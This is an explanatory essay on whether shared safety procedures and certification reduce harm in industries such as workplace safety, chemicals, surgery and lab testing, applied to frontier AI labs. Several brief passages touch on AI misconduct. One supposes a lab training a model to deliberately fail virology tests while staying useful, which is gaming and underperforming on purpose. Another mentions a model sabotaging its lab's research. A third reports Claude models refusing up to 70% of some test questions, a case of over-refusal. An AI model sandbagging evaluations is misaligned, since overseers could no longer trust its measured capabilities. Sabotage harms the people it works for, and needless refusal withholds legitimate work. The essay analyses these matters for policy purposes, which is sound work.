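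A shared AI standard could discourage labs from scrutinizing each other. Lab A has a commercial reason to expose Lab B's poor testing, but if both labs advertise that they follow the standard, a scandal at Lab B also damages Lab A's reputation. Lab A may then prefer not to examine Lab B's testing too closely.

None of this requires dishonesty. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether such organizations are less effective overall, and they suggest that a public commitment can bind staff to do their best. An engineer who has said publicly that the lab tests carefully may work harder to make that true.

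Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, developed a similar criticism of auditing in the 1990s. Auditors who cannot judge the work itself check the organization's system for controlling it. The organization then builds a system that is easy to audit, and the audit becomes a ritual that reassures people but gives them little information. An auditor of Lab B might confirm that a risk committee met every month and kept minutes, but not ask whether it ever changed a decision. Power still accepted, in The Independent, that society needs audits, "often very demanding ones", because public bodies and businesses without strict outside oversight tend towards fraud and waste.

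*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organization doesn't do what its policy says. Suppose Lab B's policy gives outside testers 20 working days with the final model. Lab B then brings the launch forward, gives the testers five days with an earlier version, and still writes "external testing complete" in the file. An auditor could discover this by comparing the access logs with the policy.

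In means–ends decoupling, an organization does everything its policy says, but the policy doesn't serve its purpose. Suppose Lab B runs the single-answer virology test on every model, on time, with complete and honest records. The scores stay level while the models become more useful to someone trying to make a virus. An auditor would find nothing wrong, and a larger fine for skipping the test wouldn't help, because Lab B already runs it every time.

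Bromley and Powell consider means–ends decoupling the more common and more consequential kind today. They argue that organizations respond to it with more complicated structures and endless reforms, and often divert resources from their main goals. In a lab, this could mean that safety researchers spend so much time filling in evaluation forms that they have none left to devise better evaluations.

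*Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) argues that efforts to make organizations follow rules can make those rules less likely to achieve their goals, so reducing one kind of decoupling can worsen another. A field is opaque when outsiders struggle to see what organizations do, what causes what, and what the results are. Precise, uniform rules with strong incentives make cheating easier to detect in such a field, but they work badly for complicated problems and leave people little room to use their judgement. The argument is theoretical, illustrated with voluntary environmental and social standards, and the paper does not measure the size of the effect.

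Frontier AI is opaque in all three ways, so drafters of a shared standard should expect this trade-off. Wijen thinks they can reduce it by designing rules around the whole problem, encouraging members to adopt the goal as their own, and allowing variants for special circumstances. For example, the standard could require a common virology test so that outsiders can compare labs, plus a second test that each lab designs to find what the common one misses.

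### Outcome rules have their own failures

These criticisms favor outcome standards only if regulators can measure the right thing early enough to act on it. A standard that limited the harm itself would avoid means–ends decoupling, because it would not matter how a lab met the limit. But in practice, an outcome standard has to measure either the actual harm, when it is too late to prevent, or an earlier proxy, which labs can manipulate.

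A limit on virology test scores, for example, gives a lab a reason to train its model to fail virology questions while remaining just as helpful in a real laboratory. A limit on reported accidents rewards labs that report fewer of them.

Rules based on actual harm are harder to cheat but take effect only after people have been hurt. That may be acceptable for a faulty hiring tool, whose maker can correct it and compensate the applicants. It is much less acceptable for a model that helps start a pandemic, or for one that nobody can recall because its weights are open.

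Regulators also have too few events to measure when disasters are rare. Suppose society would accept one catastrophe per 1,000 years of a model's use, and companies run ten models for ten years, or 100 model-years. If the true risk were ten times too high, at one in 100 per model-year, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would still be about 37% (0.99^100). A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence of safety. To be 95% confident that the risk was acceptable, regulators would need about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe.

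Penalties deter less when the damage could exceed what a company can pay. For example, a lab worth $500 billion might release a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the lab cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $5 billion. It bears at most a tenth of the risk it creates, even if the courts always find it liable.

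Regulating procedures can make sense when a company is only partly responsible for the outcome. The USDA combined HACCP with limits on Salmonella, and a meat processor challenged the limits. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department had exceeded its powers, because the tests partly measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant. A company that adapts another lab's open-weight model could make a similar objection about dangerous abilities it did not create.

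Even so, outcome standards are worth using wherever a reasonable measure exists. If a lab must both write a plan and pass a test, it has to deceive people in two ways to evade the standards, and a surprising score can reveal that the plan is not working.

### Why the hardest problems get procedures

If a regulator could easily count how many people each model helped to make a weapon, it could limit that number directly. It could also learn which procedures worked by comparing labs that used different ones. Without the count, it can do neither, so it regulates the procedures and has no results to check them against.

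Regulators therefore tend to rely on procedures for the problems where they are least able to tell whether the procedures work. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that the conditions that rule out other kinds of regulation may also make it harder for a government to determine what good management is.

A shortage of experts also pushes regulators toward regulating procedures. US agencies must write cost-benefit analyses for major rules, and Carrigan, Febrizio and Shapiro (2020) argue in *Regulating Agencies* that judging whether the calculations are right usually takes more expertise than judging how the agency did them. Similarly, an AI regulator with few biologists could confirm that Lab B had assessed the risk of an outbreak long before it could tell whether the assessment was correct.

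Supporters of management-based rules can reply that requiring a procedure nobody has fully validated may still be better than relying on a test that labs can cheat or a fine imposed after a pandemic. That is a good reason to require procedures, but not a good reason to assume that a lab following them is safe.

Food regulators can find out whether their procedures work more easily than AI regulators can. Salmonella tests are too slow to clear every shipment, but over several years they can show whether contamination is falling. AI regulators have no similar measure for catastrophes. They would need indirect evidence, such as whether a lab's tests catch a danger deliberately planted in a model.

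## Have shared procedures made other industries safer?

AI safety standards are too new for anyone to measure whether they prevent disasters. Governments have long counted workplace injuries, toxic releases and deaths after surgery, so researchers can test whether shared procedures reduced them. The results vary widely. One safety certificate cut injuries by a fifth in the United States but made no visible difference in Denmark. Members of a chemical industry program had fewer accidents than comparable companies but polluted more.

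### Careful companies and useful certificates

OHSAS 18001, the basis of today's ISO 45001, was a management-system standard for health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required companies to have certain procedures, and outside certifiers audited the companies that applied. It did not set a maximum injury rate.

If certified factories have fewer injuries than others, it may be because careful companies are more likely to apply for a certificate, which researchers call a selection effect. The work of earning and keeping the certificate could also prevent injuries, which is a treatment effect.

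Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, looked for both. They combined confidential records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certifiers with injury figures that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects from individual workplaces. They matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, then compared how injuries changed in the two groups over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences.

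Suppose, for example, that sites about to certify have 10 injuries a year and similar sites have 12. A few years later, the certified sites have 7.2 and the others have 10.8. The later figures alone would overstate the effect of certification. They show 33% fewer injuries at the certified sites, but those sites were already safer before they certified. Injuries also fell by 10% at the uncertified sites, and the same trend would have brought the certified sites down to 9. Certification therefore accounts for only the drop from 9 to 7.2, which is 20%.

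Certification to the standard reduced total injury and illness cases by an estimated 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by an estimated 24%. The standard also attracted workplaces that already had fewer cases than comparable ones.

Lab A only needs to know whether certified labs are safer on average, so it can benefit from both effects when it reads Lab B's certificate. A government that wants to make every lab certify can count only on the treatment effect, because holding the certificate no longer distinguishes careful labs once careless ones must hold it too.

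The 20% figure has two weak points. A company might hire a strict new safety manager who both applies for the certificate and prevents injuries, so some or all of the reduction could be due to the manager rather than the certificate. Employers also report the injury counts themselves, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not verify them, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The true benefit is larger than 20% if certified sites record injuries more carefully than before, and smaller if their staff don't report injuries in order to protect the certificate.

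### No further fall in Denmark

*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) used Danish data for 2010 to 2018 to compare severe accidents at 805 workplaces that adopted a certified safety system with those at 12,297 matched workplaces that did not.

Two years before certification, the Danish workplaces that later became certified already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents than other workplaces. Three years after certification, the difference was almost the same, at 15%. The total number of reportable accidents did not fall either. A buyer who preferred certified suppliers would still have chosen safer workplaces, but the certificate would not have been the reason they were safer.

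There are a few ways to reconcile this with the American result. The Danish companies may have made their improvements while preparing for the first audit, more than two years before they got the certificate. Dyreborg and colleagues accept that they can't distinguish this from selection with their data. The study could also have missed a modest benefit, a further fall of around 15% by a rough calculation from the published margins of error.

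Danish law may have affected the result as well. A 2001 law exempted certified companies from an initial state inspection (Hendriksen, Jørgensen and Jørgensen, *Interaction between OHS regulation and OHS certification in Denmark*). In practice, private certifiers took over the inspection unless someone reported an accident or a work-related illness. If the exemption still applied at the time, the study compared workplaces with private auditors to workplaces with state inspectors. Finding no difference would then mean that the auditors did about as well as the inspectors.

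Certification can also help some companies and not others. Macpherson and colleagues matched 346 companies in Ontario, Canada, that held the provincial Certificate of Recognition with 310 that did not, using data from 2009 to 2020. Injuries that kept people off work fell by 28% more at the certified companies, while injuries that cost no working time did not change. Only construction companies benefited, and large companies benefited most. The result for construction may partly reflect unmeasured differences between companies that sought certification and those that did not.

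*A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2015) covered six Iranian companies, three of them certified, and found no overall benefit from certification. Six companies are too few to settle much, but one of them shows why a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Its average injury rate fell from about 16 per 100 employees to 5 after certification, although it had already fallen from 20 to 16 in the years before.

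The American and Danish studies are much larger, and both were carefully done. Together they make it likely that certified workplaces are safer than average, but they don't establish how much of the difference certification causes.

### A chemical industry program without outside checks

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favorable opinion of it. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that all its members had to join.

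Responsible Care was almost entirely a process standard. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices in areas such as emergency planning, process safety and pollution prevention. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but left each company to decide how much. A company could meet that requirement by redesigning a factory or by using less office paper.

Each company graded its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to verify it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but, as of 2000, never had, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other.

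King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic-release reports that US law requires from factories, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

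Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. This is the opposite of the selection effect in workplace safety, and it makes sense because a company with a bad record has more to gain from the industry's good reputation.

After the program began in 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. Members improved no faster than they had before, while the rest of the industry sped up. The result was weaker when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past, because few companies joined or left during the period. They are therefore fairly confident that the program did not help, but less sure that it did harm.

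The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly 50% over those years. A member that cut its emissions by a third could have credited Responsible Care for a real reduction, even though it had fallen behind companies that never joined. AI labs could make the same mistake if they signed a common standard and then cited better safeguards each year as evidence that the standard worked, because safeguards may be improving at every lab.

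### Correcting for who joined

King and Lenox could not fully rule out that members differed from other companies in ways that made pollution harder to cut. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but don't otherwise affect the plant under study.

The paper uses Dow Chemical as an example. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make it cheaper for Dow to join Responsible Care, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Joining brings all of Dow's plants into the program, including one in Louisiana that the New Jersey pressure did not affect. If pollution in Louisiana then changes, membership is a plausible cause. This reasoning fails if Dow copies its cleaner New Jersey equipment to Louisiana, so the method depends on companies not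 spreading such improvements between plants.

The 2013 version of the study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. On average, plants owned by Responsible Care members raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase from membership was equal to nearly four years of the average decline.

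King and Lenox suggest how a safety program could have this effect. Without a program, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can learn something from the differences. A common program creates a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. After an accident, a member can also cite the program to a court or a journalist. With that protection, a company may feel less pressure to buy cleaner equipment.

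There is some evidence that the program achieved one of its stated aims, protecting the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one US chemical company did less damage to other companies after the industry set up its self-regulatory body.

### Fewer accidents at the same companies

The same two researchers also studied whether Responsible Care prevented accidents, and got a far more favorable result. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies between 1988 and 2001. It counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, which companies had to report by law.

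Members' plants had more of these accidents than other plants did (1.59 a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12), but they were also larger and more hazardous. After correcting for these differences and for the decision to join, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%.

The estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 30%, when the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants of non-members. They put the savings from that reduction at $180 million a year. The larger estimate also rests on only 304 accidents and is statistically significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%. The estimated fall in fatal accidents was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. It is reasonable to believe that the program prevented some accidents, but the 69% estimate is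 probably too high.

One program prevented accidents but failed to reduce pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, explains the difference by what each improvement cost a company and what the company gained. Fewer accidents meant lower insurance costs and fewer lawsuits. Managers could achieve much of the improvement by paying attention, and workers had good reason to cooperate because their own lives were at risk. Cutting pollution often required new equipment, and several of the chemicals were unregulated, so a company might earn nothing by releasing less of them.

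The program also put pressure on chief executives. They had to sign a yearly report and face other executives at regional meetings, which made them more likely to ask about safety. That pressure was enough where the company already wanted fewer accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that self-regulation works best as a complement to regulation.

### What outside certification added

Responsible Care had no outside certification before 2002 and required it from 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, tested whether certification reduced the number or severity of accidents. They used 10,315 yearly observations from 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010, and compared the change in accidents at members' facilities with the change at other facilities.

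They found no statistically significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so a small benefit would be hard to detect. Companies had also had 15 years to make the easy improvements. And an outside check may be unreliable if the company pays the auditor, as an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, confirmed. Still, it is hard to blame Responsible Care's failures simply on the lack of auditors, because accidents did not fall significantly further after the auditors arrived.

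The evidence on ISO 14001, the ISO standard for environmental management, is more favorable to certification. The standard has much the same structure as ISO/IEC 42001 and also lets each organization choose its own targets. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied over 3,000 US facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after accounting for earlier emissions, past compliance with the law and the decision to seek certification.

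The title refers to the standard's weak enforcement. Outside auditors check the management system, but a company doesn't have to publish what they find, and the worst penalty is losing the certificate. Potoski and Prakash show that such a standard can still do some good. Their result seems to conflict with the one on Responsible Care's certification, but the two studies measured different things. A yearly audit may be better at keeping a company working on routine emissions than at preventing a rare explosion.

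### Keeping a promise to self-regulate

Companies can also adopt a program and then not carry it out, which is policy–practice decoupling. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined under what conditions companies follow through. They studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had formally committed to policing themselves.

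Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely to if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were also much less likely to keep it, so self-regulation was least effective at the facilities that most needed to improve.

The finding about threats concerns those that push a company into making a promise, so it doesn't count against penalties in general. A company that signs to relieve pressure from a regulator has achieved its aim on the day it signs, but regular inspection afterwards gives it a reason to do the work. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

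This is a bad sign for the White House accord. Its main backers preferred it to a new regulator, and it does not require anyone in government to inspect what the signatories do next.

### One checklist for every hospital

In medicine, researchers can see what happened when a successful local procedure became a general requirement. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle and London to Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. The checklist was meant to improve communication in the surgical team and make care more consistent.

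The share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 1.5% before the checklist to 0.8% afterwards, and the share with complications fell from 11% to 7%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. Both rates fell even though teams often skipped some of the items, which led to a debate over whether the checklist itself had helped or whether the project had changed how the teams worked together.

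Hospitals around the world soon adopted the surgical safety checklist, and Ontario set out to have every hospital in the province use one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period.

| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
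|---|---|---|
| Deaths before the checklist | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Complications before | 11% | 3.86% |
| Complications after | 7% | 3.82% |

The changes in Ontario were too small to distinguish from chance, and groups at high risk, such as elderly patients, did no better than the rest. The study covered enough operations to detect a fall as large as the one in the eight hospitals, but by a rough calculation, it could have missed a reduction in deaths of up to about a fifth.

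The most worrying explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported their own use of the checklist, and Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted their claims of full compliance in an editorial published with the study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. If Leape was right, the study measured the effect of reported use of the checklist, whether or not staff did the checks.

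Other factors could explain the different results. Ontario's patients had far fewer deaths and complications to begin with, so there was less to prevent. Three months may be too short for surgical teams to change their habits. The original study was also a before-and-after comparison, and hospitals that agree to test a new safety program may be more eager to improve than other hospitals.

Scotland's experience suggests that how a procedure is introduced matters. Its hospitals adopted the surgical checklist as part of a national patient safety program. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review, reports that Ramsay and colleagues (2019) linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in deaths after surgery, using data on several million hospital admissions between 2000 and 2014. Deaths had barely been falling before the program, and patients who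 did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, which makes it less likely that Scottish hospitals were just improving generally. But the checklist was introduced alongside the program's other measures, so it is unclear how much it would have achieved alone.

An AI lab that copies another lab's procedure may not get the same safety benefit. Suppose Lab B's researchers invent a pre-release checklist, argue over every item and catch two serious flaws with it. Lab A's management may then order its staff to use the same list, and they may fill it out the afternoon before a launch and catch nothing, even though the two labs' documents would look the same.

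### Checks, counts and penalties

These results depend partly on whether outsiders checked the work, whether anyone counted the harm, and what a company lost if it did badly.

| Program | Who checked? | Who counted the harm? | What did failure cost? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHSAS 18001, United States | Certifiers | Employers, unverified | The certificate, plus the cost of injuries | Injuries and illnesses down 20% |
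| OHSAS 18001, Denmark | Certifiers | A national accident register | The certificate, plus the cost of accidents | No further fall |
| Responsible Care, pollution | Nobody for the program | Companies, in legally required reports | Little | Pollution up 15.9% relative to similar plants |
| Responsible Care, accidents | Nobody for the program, but government safety inspectors visited | Companies, in legally required reports | Lawsuits, insurance and fines | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants |
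| ISO 14001 | Certifiers | Companies, in legally required reports | The certificate | Emissions fell more than elsewhere |
| Surgical checklist, Ontario | Hospitals themselves | Provincial health records | Probably little for careless use | No significant change |

Outside checks alone do not distinguish the programs that succeeded from those that failed. Denmark had certifiers but no visible benefit, while Responsible Care reduced accidents without them. Counting the harm does not distinguish them either, because someone counted it in every case. Researchers can only study programs where the harm is on record, so the evidence comes from the industries in which procedures are easiest to evaluate. It may therefore make procedures in general look more effective than they are.

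What failure costs the company is an explanation that fits the results better. The clearest comparison is inside Responsible Care, where the same companies followed the same program under the same executives. They improved on the harm that cost them money but lagged on the harm that mostly fell on other people. This is one program, and the estimates for accidents are shaky, so the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Evidence from workplaces in general also supports it. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, found that enforcement works more consistently than other measures, though its effects are smaller.

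King and Lenox reach a similar view by comparing Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body the US nuclear industry set up to police itself. They cite Joseph Rees, who judged the Institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The Institute could take its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that oversees nuclear plants, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The Institute did so twice, and in one case the Commission inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

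King and Lenox propose that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who would not use them to hurt a rival and would know enough to tell good performance from bad. They add that becoming informed may be very difficult. They studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with strict reporting rules, and say that research like theirs would be almost impossible in many others.

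### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI only partly meets the condition of outside checks. Government testers and outside auditors have begun to take part, but much of this is voluntary, and under the White House accord the companies choose their own auditors.

Counting incidents is a much weaker check. Regulators will gradually learn from the new incident-reporting laws how often AI systems cause visible damage, but they have no equivalent of the chemical industry's toxic release reports, which gave King and Lenox a yearly figure for thousands of facilities. An outbreak that nobody traced to an AI model would never be counted. Nobody would find out from the statistics if a shared standard made AI labs' most dangerous failures 16% more likely.

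Penalties range from large fines in the EU to none under the White House accord. If the US had a federal regulator of the kind proposed in Congress, an industry body such as the planned Standards Authority could report its findings to it.

Like the nuclear operators, the labs are few and can watch each other, which helps. But a lab that delays a model for six weeks risks losing customers to a rival. Nuclear operators didn't lose customers to rivals when they closed a plant for repairs, because government regulation kept competition between them low.

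Responsible Care's record also suggests that a common procedure is most likely to reduce the AI dangers that would harm the lab itself. A lab suffers much of the damage when a thief steals its model weights or its own model sabotages its research, as a chemical company does when a plant explodes. Regular checks and a chief executive's signature may be enough to make it take more care. If a model helped a stranger make a virus, most of the victims would be outside the company and the link to the lab would be hard to prove, as with pollution. Shared procedures without inspection and penalties have the weakest record against harms of this kind.

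## What happens when organizations accept each other's results because they share a procedure?

Under mutual acceptance, one party must accept another's test results if the tests followed agreed procedures. Governments have had to do this for chemical safety tests since 1981. If a Japanese laboratory tests a pesticide by the agreed methods, French regulators may not demand a second test merely because the first took place in Japan.

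This system is the closest precedent for AI labs that want to rely on each other's results. It saves a lot of money, but scientists have argued for years about whether its best-documented tests can detect the harm they are supposed to find.

### The fraud at Industrial Bio-Test

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), in Illinois, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States in the early 1970s. It ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, more than a third of all the tests done by private laboratories in the country. Chemical companies sent its reports to regulators as evidence that their products were safe.

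IBT's staff made up some of that evidence. In a long-term study of PCBs, which industry used in paints and electrical equipment, they failed to weigh the rats at some of the required intervals. An assistant toxicologist later testified that his supervisor, Paul Wright, invented the missing weights. Staff also replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. Wright had come from Monsanto, which made the PCBs, and later returned. When a draft report called one of the products "slightly tumorigenic", Monsanto asked IBT to write "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and IBT did.

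In 1976, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noticed inconsistent data in an IBT study, and in 1983 a court convicted Wright and two others of fraud. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008) recounts that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 tests. The fraud cast doubt on 15% of the pesticides approved for use in the United States.

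The FDA responded in 1978 with rules called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), and the EPA issued similar ones in 1983. A laboratory must write a plan for each study, train its staff, calibrate its equipment, look after its animals and keep its raw data. The records should be complete enough for anyone to reconstruct the study, according to Tyl (2009), in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*. GLP is therefore a process standard that produces an audit trail, and under it Wright would have had to forge the weighing records as well as the report.

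Some people were still willing to forge results under a shared procedure. In 1991 the EPA announced that it was investigating Craven Laboratories, in Texas, for allegedly falsifying pesticide data. Craven became the first chemical testing laboratory to face charges in the United States after the FDA introduced Good Laboratory Practice (GLP).

### What countries agreed to accept

GLP in one country did little for a company that sold the same chemical in ten, because each government could still insist on its own tests. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, dealt with this through a binding decision in 1981. Its 38 members must accept each other's safety data if the laboratory followed the agreed rules. Seven other countries, including Brazil, India and South Africa, now take part on the same terms. The system, which the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition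 Law and Chemical Safety* describes, has three parts:

1. **Agreed test methods.** The OECD's Test Guidelines set out how to run each kind of test, so that laboratories in different countries measure the same thing in the same way.
2. **Agreed laboratory practice.** The OECD's version of GLP covers how a laboratory organizes, performs, records and reports a study.
3. **Government inspection.** Each country checks its own laboratories. Every ten years, inspectors from other OECD countries visit and evaluate its inspection program.

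French regulators cannot inspect every laboratory in Japan, so they rely on Japanese inspectors. They can trust those inspectors because inspectors from other countries have visited and examined their work. If the French regulators have good reason to doubt a particular laboratory, they can ask the Japanese authorities about it. Companies can also tell the OECD when a country rejects a study that met the rules.

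A government must accept the data, but it can still decide how much protection its people need. Two regulators can accept the same rat study, and one can ban the chemical while the other allows it. AI labs could make the same distinction. Lab A could accept that Lab B's model scored 52% on the virology test and still refuse to use the model because Lab A's own limit is 40%.

### How the OECD calculated a saving of EUR 309 million

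The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* compares the present system with an imaginary world in which each region developed slightly different test methods and regulators rejected some foreign data. Pesticides account for about two-thirds of the saving:

- Companies introduce 11 new pesticides a year, and each costs EUR 21.5 million to test.
- They sell each one in 3.5 regions on average, which is 2.5 regions beyond the first.
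- In each further region, they would have to repeat 35% of the testing.

The yearly saving on pesticides is therefore 11 × 21.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35, or about EUR 207 million. The OECD adds EUR 61 million for biocides such as disinfectants, EUR 45 million for new industrial chemicals, and some smaller items, for a total of EUR 318 million. Running the program costs governments and the OECD about EUR 8 million, so the net saving is roughly EUR 309 million. The system also spares nearly 33,000 animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals alone.

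The 35% is the least certain number, because nobody can observe how often regulators would reject foreign data without the agreement. It comes from a 2018 survey of the companies that benefit from the system. The OECD considers it conservative, since it implies that regulators would accept 65% of the data from methods other than their own. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure, because savings a tenth as large would still be well above the cost.

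The calculation covers money and animals but not safety. Repeating a test is wasteful if the first result was right, but it sometimes catches a mistake. Suppose a test misses a harmful chemical one time in five. A second test with independent errors would reduce the chance of missing it to one in 25. If the second country accepts the first result instead, the chance stays at one in five. Repeating the same test helps less, because both runs share the method's weaknesses. Mutual acceptance is therefore safest when the agreed method is good at finding the harm.

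### Can a well-documented test miss the harm?

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard plastics and the coatings inside food containers. It acts like a weak estrogen, and small amounts get into food. In 2008 the FDA concluded in a draft decision that BPA was safe at the levels people were exposed to. The FDA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gave special weight to two industry-funded Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) studies that found no harm at low doses. They gave much less weight to hundreds of other studies, many of which reported harm.

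Myers and colleagues argued that the agencies had misunderstood what GLP provides. It "specifies nothing about the quality of the research design", and it doesn't require a sensitive or up-to-date test. Compliance shows that the staff kept detailed records of what they did, even if they measured the wrong thing.

Their best evidence concerns positive controls. A positive control is a substance already known to cause the effect in question, which researchers give to some of the animals to check that the test works. If those animals show no effect, the test cannot detect it, and a clean result for the new chemical means nothing. In two earlier industry-funded studies of BPA, the positive control, a powerful synthetic estrogen, had no effect on any outcome. An expert panel of the US National Toxicology Program judged both studies unusable.

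A third study used a strain of rat that, for the effects in question, responded to estrogen only at more than 100 times the dose in a contraceptive pill. In Tyl's newer study of mice, the positive control did work, but Myers and colleagues objected that it took a high dose and concluded that the study could not have detected the effects of low doses of BPA.

An AI lab could use a positive control too. It could train a model to troubleshoot virology experiments, have experts confirm its skill, and then give it the single-answer test. If that model scored no higher than an ordinary one, Lab B's 52% would not be reassuring. A shared standard that required this check would give some evidence that the test is adequate, which most record-keeping rules cannot provide.

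### The defense of the official tests

Tyl had directed the mouse study and one of the rat studies being criticized, and the chemical industry had funded her research on BPA. That gave her an interest in the outcome, but several of her arguments are good.

She replied that academic studies often use few animals and measure early changes that may never lead to disease. One well-known study, which reported enlarged prostates in mice after low doses of BPA, had six or seven males in each group. Two larger studies could not reproduce the result. Tyl's mouse study had 28 animals of each sex per group in each generation, so a chance difference was less likely to look like a real effect. It also measured outcomes with a known link to harm, such as fertility.

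She defended the high dose of her positive control on the grounds that the mice ate the estrogen in their food, which is also how most people take in BPA. The body breaks down much of a swallowed hormone, so a larger dose is needed than with an injection. Some effects had appeared at a tenth of the dose in an earlier study.

Industry associations defended the records that GLP studies produce. In *Good Laboratory Practices*, Becker, Janus and colleagues (2010) point out that regulators usually receive all the raw data from a GLP study and can reach their own conclusions, whereas a journal article rarely includes so much data. They agree that regulators should weigh GLP and non-GLP studies together, but think GLP studies deserve more confidence, partly because these studies must also follow official test guidelines.

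This answers part of the objection. Making a test sensitive was always the job of the agreed test methods, not GLP. The remaining dispute is whether those methods keep up with science. Tyl notes that nearly all the newer measurements in the guidelines began in exploratory research, so the guidelines do incorporate new science. But they do so slowly, because several laboratories have to try out a new test on known chemicals before it becomes official. Congress ordered better tests for hormone-disrupting chemicals in 1996, and the EPA announced a set of procedures only in 2009, a delay longer than the whole history of large language models. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009), in *Good Laboratory Practices*, called those procedures "woefully inadequate".

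In 2023 EFSA lowered the daily intake of BPA it considered safe by a factor of 20,000. It relied mainly on effects on the immune system, so the change doesn't prove that the critics were right about mouse prostates. The argument continued, and in *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024) called for criteria to decide which studies should count.

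Regulators on two continents gave special weight to the same few BPA studies because those studies met the agreed rules. If the tests were insensitive, both regulators made the same mistake. Mutual acceptance carries this risk of shared error regardless of who was right about BPA.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

AI labs have exchanged results, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025. Each repeated work that the other had already done and, unlike chemical regulators, neither agreed to accept the other's results in place of its own.

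Both labs relaxed some of their models' safeguards so that the tests could run. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through the interface that ordinary developers use. Each lab ran its own tests, so there was no common procedure.

OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests of whether models invent facts. Its own models o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. Which lab's models did better depends on how the scorer treats a refusal, and the labs had no shared rule for that. In one test of trick prompts, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for its automated grader's mistakes.

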